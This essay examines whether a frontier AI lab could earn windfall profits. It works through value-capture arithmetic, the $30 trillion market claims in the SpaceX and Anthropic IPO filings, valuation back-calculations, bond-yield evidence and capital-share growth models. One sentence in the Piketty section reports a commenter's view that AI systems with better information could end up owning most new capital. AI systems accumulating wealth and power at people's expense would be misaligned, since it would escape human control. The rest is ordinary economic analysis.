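# Whether a transformative AI could earn an outsized share of the world's money, and why that matters for how AI labs are governed

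## What an outsized share of the world's money would mean

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did, usually by doing most of the work that people now do for pay. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a narrower term for AI that matches or beats people at most economically valuable work, though companies and contracts define it differently. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some people who run or fund these labs expect a transformative AI to bring its owner unprecedented returns, perhaps several percent of the world's annual income. Others expect rivals, suppliers, customers and governments to take most of the gain, leaving the lab a good but fairly ordinary business.

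Both camps can agree that the technology will be enormously useful. They disagree about value capture, or how much of the value it creates will go to its maker as profit.

### Value, revenue, profit and market value

Suppose a law firm uses an AI model to review contracts, and the same review by junior lawyers would have cost $1,000. If the model does the job equally well, it has created about $1,000 of value. The firm pays the lab $200, which is the lab's revenue. The lab spends $140 of that on chips, electricity, staff and training its next model, and the remaining $60 is its profit. The other $800 stays with the firm, at least until competing firms buy the same model and cut their fees, and then the clients get it.

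Revenue can grow very fast while profit stays near zero. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the three months to September 2026 but made an operating loss of $567 million, according to the company filing reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

Market value, by contrast, is the price of one share times the number of shares, and the share price is what a buyer will pay today for a claim on all future profits. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. According to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), the company was worth $2.01 trillion shortly before noon and roughly $1.75 trillion at the close. That $260 billion fall came from a lower share price, not from any change in what customers paid. Buyers in the offering had paid about $81 billion for 980 million shares at $83 each, or around 5 percent of the company.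 Market value applies the latest price to every share, including the great majority that nobody sold that day.

For a profit that grows at a steady rate, finance textbooks give a simple rule:

market value = next year's profit ÷ (required return − growth rate)

An investor who wants a 10 percent annual return and expects no growth would pay $1.75 trillion for a firm that earns $175 billion every year forever. If profits grow 5 percent a year forever, the firm needs to earn only $87.5 billion next year to justify the same price. If it makes no profit for ten years, it must earn about $450 billion a year from then on to compensate the investor for the wait. A price of about $2 trillion therefore makes sense if the company one day earns between a twentieth and a quarter of that sum each year, not the whole sum, and the amount depends heavily on when the profits start.

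### The one percent yardstick

Gross world product is the value of everything the world produces in a year. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts it at $118.2 trillion for 2025 and projects $126.3 trillion for 2026, at market exchange rates. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses the IMF's October forecast, gives a slightly higher figure. A round $120 trillion is precise enough here because the other inputs to the calculations are guesses. One percent of gross world product is then about $1.2 trillion.

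That one percent is a common threshold for windfall profits, meaning annual profits so large that only transformative AI could plausibly explain a single firm earning them. The threshold comes from *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), which proposes that AI firms promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits.

No company has come close to earning one percent of world output in a year. The most profitable company of 2025 was Google's parent, Alphabet, which earned $132.17 billion, according to 杨 (2026), in *2026 年《财富》世界 500 强排行榜揭晓*, a report on the Fortune Global 500, an annual list of the world's largest companies by revenue. That is 0.11 percent of world output. Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, earned about $161 billion in 2022, the largest annual profit on record to the end of 2025, but its profit has since fallen to $92.8 billion, according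 to 陆 (2026), in *能源企业500强排名全面下滑*. A company that earned one percent of world output would make between seven and eight times Aramco's 2022 profit.

Aramco's record profit of $161 billion may be broken in 2026. The four largest technology companies together earned $377.8 billion in the first half of the year, according to Al Bayan's *377.8 مليار دولار الأرباح النصفية لـ 4 شركات تكنولوجيا* (2026), and if they keep that pace, at least one of them will beat the record. *Samsung chip division's single-year profits beat its past 40 years of profits* (James, 2026) reports that the division expects its 2026 operating profit to exceed everything it has earned since it started making memory chips. Profits are rising quickly, but even the four technology companies combined would earn about $756 billion in a year at their first-half pace, well short of the yardstick for one firm.

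The labs are much smaller than any of these. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $68 billion a year. OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter was $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its annualised revenue, a recent sales pace stretched over twelve months, was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Together, the two labs' revenue is around $118 billion a year, or a tenth of one percent of world output. Even if both labs had no costs and kept every dollar, their combined total would be a factor of ten below the line for one firm. But Anthropic's third-quarter revenue a year earlier was only $1.4 billion. Another year of twelvefold growth would take its annual revenue past $800 billion, so present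 size alone is weak evidence of how large a lab could become.

It matters that the yardstick measures profit, because gross world product counts each bit of production once, while revenue counts the same dollar every time it changes hands. If a customer pays a lab, which pays a data centre, which pays a chip maker, all three companies record the money as sales. The 500 companies on Fortune's list had revenue of $43.1 trillion in 2025, more than a third of world output, but their profit was about $3.4 trillion, under 3 percent of world output. Dividing an AI company's hoped-for revenue by the size of the world economy therefore gives a large percentage that is a poor guide to what its owners would keep.

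### From the work AI does to the profit one firm keeps

Four factors lead from the usefulness of AI to the profit of a single firm:

profit = value of the work AI does × fraction of that value customers pay × the firm's market share × its profit margin

The value of the work covers everything AI does, whichever company's model does it. In the law firm's case, the fraction paid is $200 out of $1,000. Market share is the part of those payments that goes to the one AI company, and the margin is what remains after it has paid its costs, but before taxes and other claims of the state.

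Here is the chain worked twice, with the same amount of work each time.

| | Cautious case | Generous case |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the work AI does | $20 trillion | $20 trillion |
| Fraction customers pay | 20% | 50% |
| All AI firms' revenue | $4 trillion | $10 trillion |
| Firm's market share | 30% | 60% |
| Firm's revenue | $1.2 trillion | $6 trillion |
| Profit margin | 30% | 50% |
| Firm's profit | $360 billion | $3 trillion |
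| Share of world output | 0.3% | 2.5% |

In the cautious case, the firm keeps 1.8 cents of every dollar of work that AI does, and in the generous case it keeps 15 cents. Even in the cautious case, it earns more than twice what Aramco did in its best year. That profit is roughly what Anthropic's first-day price would require if the profits took a decade to arrive. In the generous case, the firm earns nearly as much as all 500 companies on Fortune's list combined did in 2025.

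The $20 trillion of work in the examples is about a third of what the world's workers earn. The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, estimates labour's share of output. Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) defines that share as employees' wages, benefits and employers' social contributions, plus the part of self-employed people's income that rewards their own work. In 2025 it was 52.6 percent of world output, according to the United Nations' *Reduced inequalities*. Most of the remainder is the capital share, the income of those who own machines, buildings, land and firms. Since world output is $118.2 trillion, labour income is about $62 trillion, though this figure is rough because the weight of poorer countries depends on which exchange rates are used. The claim that AI could do $20 trillion of work therefore falls well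 short of "most work", but it goes far beyond anything the labs' present revenue could reflect.

The figure is also uncertain. It values the work at today's wages, which could make it too high, because if AI can do a task for a few cents, the price won't stay at a lawyer's hourly rate for long. It could also be too low, since AI may do a great deal of work that nobody does now because people cost too much. And if AI makes the whole economy grow, one percent of it will be a larger sum, reaching $2.4 trillion if the world's output doubles.

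Even people who accept the full $20 trillion can disagree widely about profit. The cautious and generous cases assume the technology does the same things, yet their profits differ by a factor of more than eight. Most of that gap comes from the fraction paid and the market share. Raising only the margin in the cautious case, from 30 to 50 percent, increases profit from $360 billion to $600 billion, or half of one percent of world output. Keeping the margin at 30 percent and raising the fraction paid and the market share to their generous values increases profit to $1.8 trillion, which is comfortably a windfall.

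There is reason to expect this with other numbers too. The world's workers earned $62 trillion in 2025, which puts a rough ceiling on the value of existing work that AI could take over, and that is only about three times the figure in the examples. With the cautious fractions, a firm would need AI to do $67 trillion of work to reach the one percent line, more than all the world's workers earned that year. The fraction paid and the market share can vary much more. Each could be anything from a few percent to most of the whole, depending on how many companies can offer something nearly as good.

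If several can, customers make them compete on price. Economists call this commoditization. Rival products become interchangeable, the price falls towards cost, and profit shrinks. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run, make this more likely. Alex Brunicki, a partner at the investment firm Backed VC, made roughly this point about Anthropic in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market'* (Nolan, 2026), warning that cheaper industry-specific models built on open systems could reduce the share it captures. A company's "total addressable market" is the yearly revenue it would have if it sold to every possible customer. In the chain, this means assuming a market share of 100 percent and leaving out the margin, so the figure omits much of what the two sides disagree about.

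The three factors also move together, which makes the generous case more likely than it would be if they were independent. A firm whose model nobody can match could charge a large part of what the work is worth, win most of the customers and earn a high margin, all for the same reason. If two rivals caught up, all of these numbers could fall at once. A sensible forecast therefore probably has two peaks, with a lot of weight on modest outcomes and some on huge ones, and the average of the two would be an unlikely outcome. Results in between are possible (if customers pay 40 percent of what the work is worth and the firm has half the market and a 30 percent margin, the figure is $1.2 trillion), but they require some barrier that protects a few firms rather than just one.

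A 30 percent margin is already high. The companies on Fortune's list averaged just under 8 percent after tax in 2025, and Aramco, whose oil is among the cheapest in the world to produce, made about 21 percent. An AI firm also has to buy chips and electricity from suppliers who know how much it needs them, and Samsung's extraordinary year hints at how well those suppliers may do.

A 25 percent tax would cut the generous firm's profit from $3 trillion to $2.25 trillion, still nearly 1.9 percent of world output. But a government facing a company of that size could also impose a special levy, control its prices or take an ownership stake, and it would probably use at least one of these tools. Between 2015 and 2025, labour's share of world output fell by 0.4 percentage points, and the United Nations considers even that a concern for inequality. A single firm at the yardstick would earn a profit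 two and a half times as large as that shift.

### Why long odds still matter for governance

A small chance of a very large profit is worth a lot of money today. For example, if investors require a 10 percent return, a one-in-ten chance of earning $1.2 trillion a year forever, starting in a decade, is worth about $460 billion now. This affects who invests. OpenAI "remains far off from profitability", in words quoted by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, but is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It also gives labs a reason to move faster, because most of the profit would go to whoever leads. And it makes it more important who holds the residual claim, the right to whatever is left after everyone with a fixed or capped claim has been paid. The people in control need not hold that right. In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1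 Registration Statement* (2026), the special shares that elect most of the board, and those that give the founders 50.1 percent of the general stockholder vote, carry no economic rights. The residual claim belongs to other shareholders, who have been able to buy and sell it since November.

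## The $30 trillion market that SpaceX and Anthropic described to investors

In May 2026, SpaceX became one of the few believers in very large AI returns to put a number on them in a legal document. Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company also owns xAI, the lab that makes the Grok models. When SpaceX filed to sell shares to the public, it told investors that it had identified "the largest actionable total addressable market in human history", which it put at $28.5 trillion a year, excluding China and Russia. *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market* (Lichtenberg, 2026) breaks down that total.

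| Part of the market | SpaceX's estimate of yearly revenue |
|---|---|
| Space services | $370 billion |
| Satellite internet and mobile | $1.6 trillion |
| AI infrastructure | $2.4 trillion |
| AI consumer subscriptions | $760 billion |
| Digital advertising | $600 billion |
| AI applications for businesses | $22.7 trillion |

SpaceX counts the advertising as AI, which brings the AI total to $26.5 trillion, or 93 percent of the market. Its revenue in 2025 was $18.7 billion, most of it from satellite internet.

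Anthropic's figure was slightly higher. In August 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company was preparing to tell investors its market exceeded $30 trillion. People familiar with the plans expected Anthropic to use the figure to argue for a high valuation and further heavy spending on infrastructure (Chang, 2026, *Anthropic prepares IPO pitch centered on a $30 trillion AI market*).

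### Counting wages as if they were sales

Trade statistics don't list a market like this, so a company has to construct its own estimate. Nolan explains that Anthropic reportedly started from all the work its models could do, in fields such as law, accounting, engineering and outsourced office work, rather than from what its customers now spend on software. The basic method is to list the tasks that AI could perform, find out what people earn for performing them, and add up those earnings. If a country has a million accountants on $80,000 a year and AI could do half of their work, accounting contributes $40 billion to the market. Vested Finance's *Anthropic claims a potential $30T market* describes the result as "closer to a payroll than a market".

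Older business software made workers more productive but rarely replaced them, so its makers competed for companies' software budgets. A company selling a model that writes a program from start to finish is competing for the money that would otherwise go to a programmer's salary. Alex Brunicki, the investor who warned about cheaper open systems, accepts this logic and describes the market for such products as "essentially the labor market for that work output".

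SpaceX's $22.7 trillion for business applications must also come mostly from workers' pay. Businesses outside China spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on enterprise software, according to the technology analyst Ben Bajarin, quoted in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). SpaceX's figure is fifteen times as large, and software budgets alone could hardly grow enough to reach it. China and Russia produce a little under a fifth of world output, so if their workers receive a typical share of that output, workers everywhere else earn about $50 trillion a year. SpaceX's estimate is roughly 45 percent of that.

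Fred Hickey, who edits the investment newsletter *The High-Tech Strategist*, called Anthropic's number absurd because the whole United States economy produces only $32.5 trillion a year. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since Anthropic sells to the rest of the world too. $30 trillion is about half of the $62 trillion that all the world's workers earn. That is a large share, given that much of the pay goes to people who build, drive, nurse and cook, but it is arithmetically possible if AI can do most kinds of work.

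AI companies' revenue would be less than what workers are now paid for the same work, because customers have little reason to switch from a person to a machine unless the machine costs less. The law firm in the earlier example pays $200 for a contract review that used to cost $1,000. If every customer got the same discount, $30 trillion of pay would become $6 trillion of revenue for all AI companies together.

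Those companies would then have to divide it. SpaceX and Anthropic are largely counting the same work, and OpenAI and Google are pursuing the same customers. SpaceX's AI figure and Anthropic's add up to more than $56 trillion, which is nearly everything the world's workers earn. At most one of the two can win most of the market it claims, and quite possibly neither will.

The fall in price is probably the biggest omission, because it undermines the method itself. Today's wage is the price of work that only people can do. If competition between labs cuts the price of a contract review from $1,000 to $20, the client gets the same review, but the labs would have to sell fifty reviews for every one that lawyers did before to bring in the original $1,000. Demand may well grow, since a firm that checks only its largest contracts might check all of them, but it may not grow enough to offset the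 fall in price. Wages could drop too. Accountants who compete with a cheap machine might accept lower pay to keep their jobs, which would reduce how much the lab could charge.

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, points out in *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026) that the scenarios with the largest AI market are also the ones in which many people lose well-paid jobs. He expects some governments to require companies to keep human jobs or to go on paying the people they dismiss, and he expects stronger pressure for taxes on wealth and perhaps on AI income. Governments are therefore likely to try harder to recover some of the $30 trillion as AI companies take more of it.

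With the cautious fractions from the earlier calculation, one company would earn a profit of $540 billion from a $30 trillion market, less than half the windfall threshold. With the generous fractions, it would earn $4.5 trillion, almost four times the threshold.

### Uber's $6 trillion and the case for the figure

Uber made a similar claim before it went public in 2019. It put its addressable market at $6 trillion by adding up the value of all the miles people travel in private cars and on public transport worldwide. Analysts criticised this as marketing. Uber had counted the full current cost of an activity it hoped to replace, just as the AI companies count salaries. People drove most of those miles themselves and had no plans to hire a driver.

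Uber's revenue in 2024 was about $44 billion, or 0.7 percent of the $6 trillion, so the market estimate was useless as a sales forecast. But Uber survived and became profitable, so investors can learn little from an inflated market estimate about whether the company behind it is good or bad.

Brunicki defended Anthropic's number, telling Nolan that professional investors will read it more as a mission statement than as a forecast, and will build their own models from the company's contracts, current markets and product plans. He thinks they will pay closer attention to nearer-term targets, such as Anthropic's reported aim of close to $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade, which is about 0.7 percent of the claimed market.

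This fairly describes how a fund manager works, but it is a weaker defence of publishing the figure, because Brunicki himself expects small investors to be more likely to take it at face value. Damodaran is harsher, calling addressable market estimates "a gaming tool in the hands of founders, venture capitalists and bankers" and the $22 trillion that bankers estimated for xAI "more hallucination than estimate". The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity* makes what seems the most useful criticism for judging such numbers, that Uber, SpaceX and Anthropic each widened the definition of their market until the total no longer ruled anything out. A market estimate is supposed to set a ceiling, but one equal to half of all wages would be compatible with almost any share price.

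### Working backwards from a $2 trillion price

Damodaran instead starts with the price and works out what the company would have to earn to justify it. In August 2026, when people expected Anthropic to go public at a valuation of about $2 trillion, he calculated that it would need close to $1.2 trillion in yearly revenue if the AI market takes ten years to mature, and close to $2 trillion if it takes fifteen.

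The calculation depends on a few assumptions. Damodaran sets the cost of capital, which is the yearly return investors demand for investing in this company instead of elsewhere, at 10 percent. He considers that right for a business of above-average risk. He also assumes an after-tax operating margin of 30 percent, so the company keeps $30 of every $100 in sales after running costs and taxes. And he has to choose when rapid growth ends and the company becomes a mature business.

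The ten-year answer comes from solving the earlier valuation rule for profit instead of market value. An investor who pays $2 trillion today and wants a 10 percent annual return needs the company to be worth 2.6 times as much in ten years. The calculation assumes that profits grow by 3 percent a year after that, a rate that reproduces both of Damodaran's answers.

value needed in ten years = $2 trillion × 1.10¹⁰ ≈ $5.2 trillion

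profit needed = $5.2 trillion × (0.10 − 0.03) ≈ $360 billion

revenue needed = $360 billion ÷ 0.30 ≈ $1.2 trillion

Waiting fifteen years raises the required value to about $8.4 trillion, because it keeps compounding. That value would require nearly $600 billion of profit and nearly $2 trillion of revenue.

A profit of $360 billion is only 0.3 percent of today's world output, and even the fifteen-year case comes to 0.5 percent. The true shares would be smaller, since the world economy will have grown in the meantime. If world output in dollars rises 5 percent a year, $360 billion will be less than 0.2 percent of it in a decade. So Anthropic's price doesn't require a windfall, although many people take it as proof that investors expect AI to take over the economy. For the same assumptions to produce a profit of one percent of today's world output, Anthropic would have to be worth about $6.6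 trillion, more than Apple, which was the most valuable company in the world in November 2026 at $5.1 trillion.

Even so, $2 trillion is a high price. To go from the present $68 billion a year to $1.2 trillion in ten years, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by a third every year. It would then equal 80 percent of what Bajarin says businesses outside China now spend on enterprise software. The $1.2 trillion figure also assumes a high profit margin. At Saudi Aramco's 21 percent, Anthropic would need about $1.7 trillion in revenue, and at the 8 percent average of Fortune's 500 largest companies, it would need more than $4.5 trillion. If Anthropic also has to sell new shares to pay for data centres, each existing share will earn a smaller part of the profit, so total profit will have to be higher still.

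Damodaran ran the same exercise for the whole industry. He took $5 trillion as the combined price of all companies that sell AI products and services, and assumed a lower margin of 20 percent because not every firm can charge premium prices. The industry would then need $5 trillion of revenue in ten years, or more than $8 trillion in fifteen. In the ten-year case, its combined profit would be $1 trillion, which is under one percent of today's world output. He thought $5 trillion was probably too low, and later valuations support that. By late November, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI had a combined value of about that much, before counting the AI businesses of Google or Microsoft (though part of SpaceX's value is for rockets and satellites).

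This industry total also gives the $30 trillion figure some support. Revenue of $5 trillion is more than three times the spending on enterprise software that Bajarin cites. Current valuations therefore make sense only if AI companies draw revenue from well beyond software budgets, and wages are the obvious source. The market estimates identify the right source of revenue, even if their totals are much too large to be a guide to any company's sales.

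Damodaran writes that his method shows only that the $22 trillion market is fiction and that last year's fast growth doesn't justify buying Anthropic's shares regardless of price. He doesn't conclude that the company is overpriced, because the method can't establish whether it is worth $2 trillion.

### Two record share sales

SpaceX went public first, in June 2026. It raised about $75 billion, more than any company had raised in a first sale of shares, at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. The company was worth $2.1 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and about $1.95 trillion on 19 November, according to ABC News.

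Anthropic broke the record that day by raising $81.3 billion. Private investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. At the offering price, it was worth about $1.5 trillion, and it closed its first day at $1.75 trillion, up about 17 percent.

In the weeks before the sale, some investors began to talk of a valuation of $1.5 to $1.7 trillion, down from $2 trillion, Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter post on the filing. They did so after Anthropic told investors that its third-quarter revenue was 45 percent higher than in the previous quarter, when it had more than doubled, and warned in its prospectus that growth would slow further, possibly by a lot. The claimed size of the market hadn't changed, which is decent evidence for Brunicki's view that serious buyers look at recent sales and pay little attention to the $30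 trillion.

Investors are right to watch Anthropic's sales closely, because their returns depend heavily on next year's revenue. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated the ten-year return for an investor who bought at a $2 trillion valuation, assuming that revenue after next year grew at Alphabet's best ten-year pace. If next year's revenue is about $82 billion, the investor earns between 2.2 and 4.5 percent a year, less than the roughly 5 percent available on a US Treasury bond. If it is $193 billion, the investor earns between 11.4 and 13.9 percent a year. Anthropic had published only six quarters of results at that point, too few to tell which revenue figure is more likely. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) asked whether any reasonable projection would value the company at close to $2 trillion.

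The dot-com boom is an obvious comparison. In October 1999, the 199 internet stocks followed by the Morgan Stanley analyst Mary Meeker were worth $450 billion, about 21 times their combined sales of $21 billion. Anthropic was worth nearly 26 times its annualised third-quarter revenue at its first-day close. It is growing fast enough that this ratio could look sensible within a couple of years, and unlike many of the companies in Meeker's group, it has very large paying customers. Still, the crash that followed the dot-com boom wiped out investors who had been right about how important the internet would become.

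### What prices can reveal about beliefs

A share price combines everything that might happen to a company into one number. Very different beliefs can lead to the same price, so the price is a poor way to tell whether investors believe in a windfall. On the assumptions used above, each of the following would justify Anthropic's first-day value of $1.75 trillion.

| What investors believe about yearly profit in ten years | Chance of a windfall |
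|---|---|
| It will certainly be about $320 billion | None |
| It will be $1.2 trillion with a 10 percent chance, otherwise about $220 billion | 1 in 10 |
| It will be $1.2 trillion with a 26 percent chance, otherwise nothing | About 1 in 4 |

An investor who sees Anthropic as a very good software company can therefore trade at the same price with one who sees it as a small chance at a large share of the world economy. The price does roughly rule out a widespread belief that a windfall for Anthropic is more likely than not, because even a 50 percent chance would by itself make the company worth $3.3 trillion.

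Even that conclusion calls for caution. Buyers in the offering took only about 5 percent of the company, so the most enthusiastic few may have set the price for everyone. Many large investors also buy some of every big AI company without deciding which will win, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted they would. A shareholder pays only for the profit she expects to receive. If she believes AI will earn enormous sums but governments will tax most of them away, she will offer less. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns on its cover that the company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh stockholders' interests against a public purpose. Buyers who take that warning seriously will also offer less.

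Sudden price changes can be more informative than price levels because they show how investors respond to one piece of news. When Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, left in 2026 to found a company, Alphabet's market value fell by 5.4 percent, or more than $100 billion, according to Damodaran. Other news may have contributed to the fall. But if investors did subtract that much over one scientist's departure, they must think that leadership in AI is worth a great deal and that a few people can take it with them when they leave.

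Transformative AI should also affect share prices in a less obvious way, through interest rates. Economists often describe the long-run interest rate, after inflation, with a short formula:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + (dislike of uneven consumption × expected growth)

Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save today, so borrowers have to offer a higher interest rate to attract money. If impatience is 1 percent and the dislike of uneven consumption is 1, expected growth of 2 percent gives a rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 20 percent gives a rate of 21 percent. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that an expected catastrophe would also raise rates, because people have little reason to save for a future they don't expect to see. They take low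 long-term rates as evidence that markets don't expect transformative AI soon, whether it turns out well or badly.

Treasuries yielded roughly 5 percent in late 2026, including compensation for inflation. Yields would be far higher if investors generally expected explosive growth. Investors could still see a small chance of such growth without it being noticeable in yields, because government deficits, inflation and central banks move yields more than a slight change in beliefs about AI would.

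Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to get around this problem in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). They found that long-term US bond yields typically fell around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In a standard economic model, this means that investors lowered their expectations of growth, or thought extreme outcomes (extinction or an end to scarcity) had become less likely. This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect if the releases had persuaded investors that transformative AI was near. The study covers a small number of releases, all from before the much more capable models of 2026, so it is better evidence of what investors believed then than of what they believe now.

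Higher interest rates would also reduce what a future profit is worth today. If investors required a return of 15 percent a year instead of 10, the $360 billion profit that justified a price of $2 trillion would justify only about $740 billion. Some people who expect AI to transform the economy may therefore see less reason to pay a high price for AI shares than people who expect only an excellent business. For the same reason, a rising share price doesn't clearly show that investors expect such a transformation. The only belief that clearly raises the price is that one company will keep an unusually large share of the gain.

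Long-term contracts are a different sort of evidence, because they show what the company is prepared to bet. Tully reports that Anthropic's seven main infrastructure agreements total $630 billion, and that the company cannot cancel about 70 percent of that, or $441 billion. Spread over five years, the length of its leases for Google's chips, the fixed part would be around $88 billion a year. Anthropic's managers evidently expect revenue to grow well past its present $68 billion, but they could sign these contracts without expecting anything like a windfall. But many of Anthropic's customers pay according to use and have made no multi-year commitment.

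## Economic models in which machines do nearly all the work

The estimates of a $30 trillion market start from what workers earn today. Economists who study long-run growth ask what would happen to wages and profits if machines could do whatever workers do. The strongest theoretical case for enormous returns is *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by Stanford economist Philip Trammell and podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. They argue that after full automation, nearly all income will go to people who own capital.

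Trammell and Patel's essay revisits the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality keeps growing unless wars, taxes or spendthrift heirs interrupt it. Rich people save more and earn better returns, so their capital grows faster than everyone else's. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because extra machines have so far made workers more valuable, but that he will probably be right once machines can run without workers.

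### How easily a machine can replace a worker

The disagreement is about the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly firms switch between machines and workers when the relative cost of the two changes. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of using machines, and firms respond by using 0.5 percent more machines per worker, the elasticity is 0.5.

When the elasticity is below one, machines and workers mostly complement each other. A carpenter gets little from a third hammer, so a glut of hammers lowers their price and raises carpenters' wages. Trammell and Patel compare the owners of capital to a few people who own every oasis in a desert. If they keep digging until the desert is a swamp, they'll have far more water to sell but earn less from it. When the elasticity is above one, additional machines stay useful even as their number grows.

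Economists usually write this as a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output:

output = [0.4 × K^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.6 × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is the stock of capital, L is the amount of labour and σ is the elasticity. K, L and output all start at 1, and 0.4 and 0.6 are the shares of income that owners and workers receive at the start. (At exactly σ = 1 the formula breaks down, and economists use its limit, K^0.4 × L^0.6.) In a competitive market the capital share is then:

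capital share = 0.4 × (K ÷ output)^((σ−1)/σ)

Suppose the stock of machines grows a hundredfold while the number of workers stays the same.

| Elasticity | Output | Capital share | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times as large | 0.7% | 2.7 times as large |
| 1 | 6.3 times as large | 40% | 6.3 times as large |
| 2 | 21 times as large | 87% | 4.6 times as large |
| Unlimited | 41 times as large | 98.5% | Unchanged |

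If the elasticity of substitution between machines and labor is 0.5, owners with a hundred times as many machines earn about 3 percent of what they used to. If it is 2, the same increase in machines gives them 87 percent of a much larger total income. Wages also rise in that case, so workers can become better off even when capital's share is close to one, though they fall far behind the owners.

With unlimited substitution, each new machine adds as much as the one before it, because nobody has to operate it. Output then grows along with the stock of machines:

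growth = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wears out

This route to growth can be slow. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, each dollar of capital goes with about 29 cents of output a year, and 5 percent of capital wears out annually. If people invest 20 percent of output, growth is less than 1 percent a year. If a dollar of machines produced a dollar of output each year, the same investment rate would give 15 percent growth. Faster depreciation would reduce that growth. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, depreciate by 30 percent a year. At that rate, even machines this productive would bring growth only if people invested more than 30 percent of output.

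Explosive growth needs machines that keep improving as well as multiplying. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which AI automates both research and production. In these models, more output pays for more research, which makes the machines more productive, so growth speeds up.

### The evidence from the past, and the replies

Trammell and Patel don't claim that any of this has happened yet. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital doesn't easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Among the most advanced economies, those with more capital per worker have a smaller share of income going to capital. Inventors mostly look for ways to save labour, which suggests that labour is the scarce input.

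The claim is about a change in technology and doesn't require every job to disappear. It can hold even if people still pay to hear a human violinist, as long as enough buyers accept machine-made music to keep spending from shifting heavily towards human performers as the machine-made kind becomes plentiful. The essay leaves open when this change will happen.

In his reply, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) separates the claim that labour's share of income goes to zero from the claim that a worldwide tax on capital is then almost the only way to prevent extreme inequality. The two claims need different premises. Substituting machines for labour is enough to bring capital's share to one, but ever-growing inequality among owners also requires some of them to save more, or earn better returns, than others for generations.

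The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Dos Capital* that economic arguments about AI often leave key assumptions unstated, and that some of these are false or even absurd. The assumption of secure ownership deserves suspicion. A commenter on the essay argued that rapid change would create new kinds of capital that people couldn't easily buy into, and that AI systems with better information would end up owning most of it. Trammell himself notes in a footnote that new kinds of goods might keep appearing that slow capital-driven growth, though he thinks they are unlikely to hold it back forever and knows of nobody who has modelled this formally.

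### From all owners to one firm

Even if Trammell and Patel are right about all of this, they have shown only that owners as a class would receive nearly everything, and there are a great many owners. In the model that Korinek and colleagues use, markets are perfectly competitive, and payments to workers and owners of capital add up to the value of output, leaving no extra profit. An AI lab in such an economy earns the going return on the capital it owns, as any other company does.

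If the ratio of capital to output that Korinek and colleagues use for the United States held everywhere, the world's capital would be worth roughly $420 trillion. At their rate of return, 11.5 percent a year before depreciation, a firm would need more than $10 trillion of capital to earn one percent of world output. If full automation sent all income to capital, the firm would need less, but still one percent of the world's capital, or about $4.2 trillion at today's amounts. It would also have to own those assets, and AI labs rent much of their computing power.

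Controlling the supply of a product doesn't guarantee a large share of the world's income. Trammell and Patel mention that two private firms grow 60 to 80 percent of America's carrots, which adds almost nothing to inequality because people spend so little on carrots. A lab could likewise dominate the supply of AI models and still earn a small share of world income if models became cheap.

In another footnote, they write that most profits from a new technology have historically gone to the owners of its complements, the things people use alongside it. Railways, for example, mostly enriched people who traded goods that trains could now carry cheaply. They add that developers still tend to get more than the average firm, and that many of the most useful complements belong to companies founded with the technology in mind.

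Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive and investor, co-wrote a study of 51 company deployments of AI. Agents that called in people only when needed gave a median productivity gain of 71 percent. In *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, Graylin (2026) argues that this gain goes first to the company using the AI and later to its customers. He also cites Cisco, which sold the equipment that carried internet traffic and became the world's most valuable company in March 2000, at about $555 billion. Its shares then lost at least 86 percent and didn't return to their peak until December 2025, although the internet grew as much as people had hoped. Cisco's revenue kept growing, so its history is a warning about share prices and can't establish that an AI lab would earn little. The deployment study is more relevant, but it describes customers who could choose among several good models.

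### What could concentrate the gain

A lasting technical lead is the simplest way for one firm to earn more. How much it can charge depends on how much better its model is than the next-best one. If a rival's model reviews a contract acceptably for $20, the leader can charge only $20 plus whatever its better review is worth to the client, even if a lawyer would have cost $1,000. A firm with a lead of a few months has to pay for another training run every few months to keep it.

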